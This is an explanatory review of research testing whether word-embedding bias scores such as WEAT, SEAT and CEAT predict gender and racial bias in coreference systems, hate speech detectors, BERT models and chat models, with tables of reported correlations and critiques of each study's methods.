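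- Detecting hate speech in English tweets. The team labelled 10,000 tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither, and checked whether the system worked equally well on each group.
- Detecting hate speech in Spanish tweets, with women and migrants as the groups of interest.

They measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases the system finds). If WEAT reliably predicted these gaps, its scores would show a clear positive correlation with them in every comparison.

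| Task | Correlation between WEAT and the gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | moderate and positive |
| English coreference, fastText | none |
| English hate speech | none overall; for recall, positive after changing the vectors but negative after changing the text |
| Spanish hate speech, women | never positive; moderately negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | none overall; a few positive and negative results in narrow conditions |

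The training method could also reverse the gap. In systems using unmodified vectors trained on English tweets, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because they come from fewer embeddings and use new word lists. The existing Spanish translation of WEAT was unsuitable because its nouns for both science and art are almost all grammatically feminine, like "ciencia" and "novela", and nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

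They conclude that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, although they consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing. All their tasks involved classifying text or linking words in it, so they leave open whether WEAT better predicts the behavior of systems that generate text.

### When the score and the task use the same words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the correlation was missing because the tests covered different stereotypes. Caliskan's test of mathematics and arts concerns school subjects, while WinoBias concerns jobs, and an embedding could be very stereotyped about one but not the other.

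They therefore took the words for WEAT from the test data. For coreference, the target words were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and the attribute words were "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they found the words most typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group, then selected from them by hand. They produced 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias and calculated the Spearman correlation between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F-score:

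| Gender gap in the system | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with Caliskan's three gender tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Coreference, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words turned a correlation of about zero into a very strong one for coreference, but made little difference for hate speech. RNSB, the classifier-based score from the WEFE comparison, showed the same pattern with weaker correlations (0.56 to 0.67 for coreference). Matching also made little difference for racial bias in hate speech detection. Across gender and race, only one of the 24 correlations for hate speech with matched words had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

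Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resolution depends more on single words than hate speech detection does. A coreference system has to link "she" to either "physician" or "secretary", which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a hate speech detector also has to use the rest of the tweet.

The high correlations are also limited evidence because Katô and Miyao varied the bias by altering the vectors of the WinoBias jobs and pronouns, along with similar words. When they tested Caliskan's lists, they altered the vectors of the words on those lists instead. The experiment therefore shows that moving "secretary" towards "she" changes both the score and the system's choice, but not that WEAT could correctly rank two unaltered embeddings.

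A WEAT score of zero also doesn't guarantee a fair system. At that score, the coreference systems still had an F-score about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT instead of testing the system. Their study shows that an embedding's bias can affect the systems that use it, but the practical advice from Goldfarb-Tarrant's team still holds. Choosing which words to match requires detailed knowledge of the task, and by the time one has it, one can usually test the system directly.

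### From words to sentences: SEAT and CEAT

BERT and later language models have no single fixed vector per word to enter into WEAT. To get around this, May and colleagues proposed the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in 2019, which puts each word into a plain sentence and applies WEAT's formula to the sentence vectors. *MABEL* (2022), a paper on debiasing, gives "This is a [word]" as a typical template.

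May and colleagues found many significant associations, but the newer models seemed less biased than older ones. They didn't trust this result, because the scores of some models changed in ways that made little sense. They suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of sentence similarity in these models. In either case, SEAT results might apply only to the words and sentences tested.

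*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports erratic scores when the templates contain more context. BERT showed significant bias on most of Caliskan's tests, but after debiasing it showed no significant bias on four of six. The paper treats this result as a weakness of SEAT, not as proof that the bias was gone.

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in 2021, replaces the templates with sentences that people wrote. It draws many samples of sentences containing each word, calculates an effect size for each sample and combines the results. The same word lists can give a large effect in some samples and a small or reversed one in others. The spread of effects is more informative than a single template's score, but it also means that a model has no single degree of association between, say, women and the arts.

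### Can "the woman is a plumber" override the stereotype?

A model that computes a new vector for "plumber" in each sentence could in principle move the word towards the female side whenever the sentence says the plumber is a woman. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using a Dutch BERT model they had trained on 508 books.

Klein's team first located a gender direction in the model, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for static vectors. They used a linear classifier rather than a principal component, and trained it on pairs such as "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen) in real sentences. It identified the gender of words it hadn't seen in training with about 92% accuracy. The team then built 5,148 short sentences, such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber), and checked which side of the classifier's boundary the profession's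 vector fell on.

Many Dutch professions have a basic form that can refer to anyone and a separate female form. For the basic form, the reported accuracies translate into these shares of vectors on the male side:

| Profession | "The man is a …" | "The woman is a …" |
|---|---|---|
| mostly done by men | 93% | 91% |
| mostly done by women | 40% | 40% |

Whether a vector fell on the male or female side depended on the profession or an explicitly female ending. The subject of the sentence made almost no difference. With forms such as "directrice" (female director), 83% of the vectors for mostly male professions fell on the female side.

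Part of the male lean may come from grammar, because the basic forms were historically masculine. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate grammar from stereotype. But grammar doesn't explain why professions such as nursing fell mostly on the female side even when the sentence was about a man.

This is good evidence that a model with context-dependent vectors can keep a fixed association much like GloVe's. But the evidence comes from one small model trained on about 26 million words, and larger models may make better use of context. The experiment also measured only vectors, so it doesn't show how a translation program or search engine built on the model would behave.

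### GloVe's associations in newer language models

Chen, West and Gonen (2026) make a more direct comparison with GloVe in *Guilt by Association*. They collected 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as "a cosmetics store", "wrestling" and "geometry", mainly from Caliskan's word lists. They labelled each one female or male, then calculated its association score in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors using five female and five male words. The score matched the label for all 124 concepts.

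Full agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a score only needed the right sign to count, and the closest scores were only 0.003 from zero. The concepts also came largely from lists that researchers had chosen for their gender associations.

Chen and colleagues then gave nine language models sentences about a person of unknown gender and asked which gender the person was likely to be. In the direct version, the person has something to do with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect version, the concept is only nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). After an indirect mention of a female concept, 34.8% of answers were female, compared with 14.2% after a neutral sentence. Averaged over all concepts, indirect mentions shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as direct mentions did.

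In four of the models, none trained to follow instructions, the team could also measure the probability that the next word would be "she" or "he". The odds shifted toward the stereotyped gender for 119 of the 124 concepts in the indirect version and for 111 in the direct version. The average shift in the indirect version roughly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender.

The sign of a concept's GloVe score therefore predicts which way these models will lean in over 90% of the indirect cases. This supports the claim that the old associations reappear, but the prediction is crude. The human labels would have given exactly the same predictions, so GloVe added nothing to them. The study also compares only directions. It doesn't test whether concepts with higher GloVe scores cause larger shifts, so it can't show whether the scores predict how strongly a system will lean.

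### Asking chat models to sort words

Companies often don't publish the vectors inside their chat models, and they train the models to avoid openly prejudiced answers. A survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), therefore looks for hidden bias in word associations, generated text and decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested word associations and decisions in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025).

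Their association test asks a model to write one of two group labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", next to each word on a shuffled list. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ the words stereotypically linked to each, and $N(s,X)$ the number of words from $X$ that the model gives to $s$, then

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

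The score is 1 if every choice follows the stereotype, 0 if the choices are balanced and −1 if every choice contradicts it. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts and found bias for 19 of them. The effects were strongest for race and moderate for gender stereotypes about science, careers and power. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. Yet GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. For instance, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, it said so 98% of the time.

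The companies have since replaced these models, but the result shows that the associations from the original IATs persisted through a complete change of technology, and that training a model to reject prejudiced statements doesn't necessarily remove those associations.

### From associations to decisions

To test whether the associations also appear in decisions, Bai and colleagues gave the models decisions involving the same stereotypes. In one, a model invents profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The decisions disadvantaged the stereotyped group more often than chance, again for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word test.

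In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. One point is the distance from balanced to fully stereotyped. The paper describes this as an increase in the "chance", but 2.68 is an odds ratio, so it would raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

This link is partly built into the study's design. GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its decision may have followed the word choices it had just written. The decision also closely mirrored the word test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how well it represents real use. The bias shrank when the questions were less similar to the word test. When they asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 agreed that a female student should study science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time.

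Bai's team also compared the word test with WEAT scores. They had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they used two embedding models that OpenAI sells separately. The correlation between the two measures was 0.36 across individual prompts (13% of the variance) and 0.72 when results were averaged by stereotype. The embedding scores were also related to GPT-4's decisions, but less strongly than GPT-4's own word choices were. An embedding from the same company can therefore be a fair guide to which stereotypes to look for, but it is a poor predictor of how the model will answer a particular question.

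A medical version of the experiment weakens the case for forecasting. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All ten showed stereotyped associations, and 66% of valid decisions followed the stereotype. But the categories with the strongest associations weren't those with the most biased decisions (both scores run from −1 to 1):

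| Category | Association score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Jia and colleagues state in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but their results section reports the opposite. For DeepSeek's chat model, the odds ratios are all below 1, and as low as 0.055 for gender, so higher association scores went with far fewer stereotyped decisions. They suggest that obvious bias triggers the model's safety training while subtler bias does not, but miscoding one of the two variables would produce the same pattern. Until the cause is known, the study is evidence that stereotypes persist in newer models, but not that association scores predict their decisions.

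### One model, many prompts

Using a fixed score to predict a system's behavior also assumes that the system's degree of bias is fixed. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, asked six language models to write as Indian professionals with a given gender, job and personality. They scored 23,400 texts with a formula derived from Caliskan's. For each sentence, they took its cosine similarity to an average of male-stereotyped sentences and subtracted its cosine similarity to an average of female-stereotyped ones. Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence.

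Personas with traits such as narcissism produced more stereotyped writing than personas with socially desirable traits, though the effect varied between models and languages. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of texts and judged the text written with an assigned personality to be more stereotyped in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This is stronger evidence that personality affects the writing than that the score measures stereotyping, because Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the score and the annotators agreed about the same pair. If a line in the prompt can change how stereotyped a model's writing is, a single score can't describe the model in every use.

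Some biases may not come from the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases while they try out options and make decisions. Scores computed from an embedding of existing text could not predict such biases.
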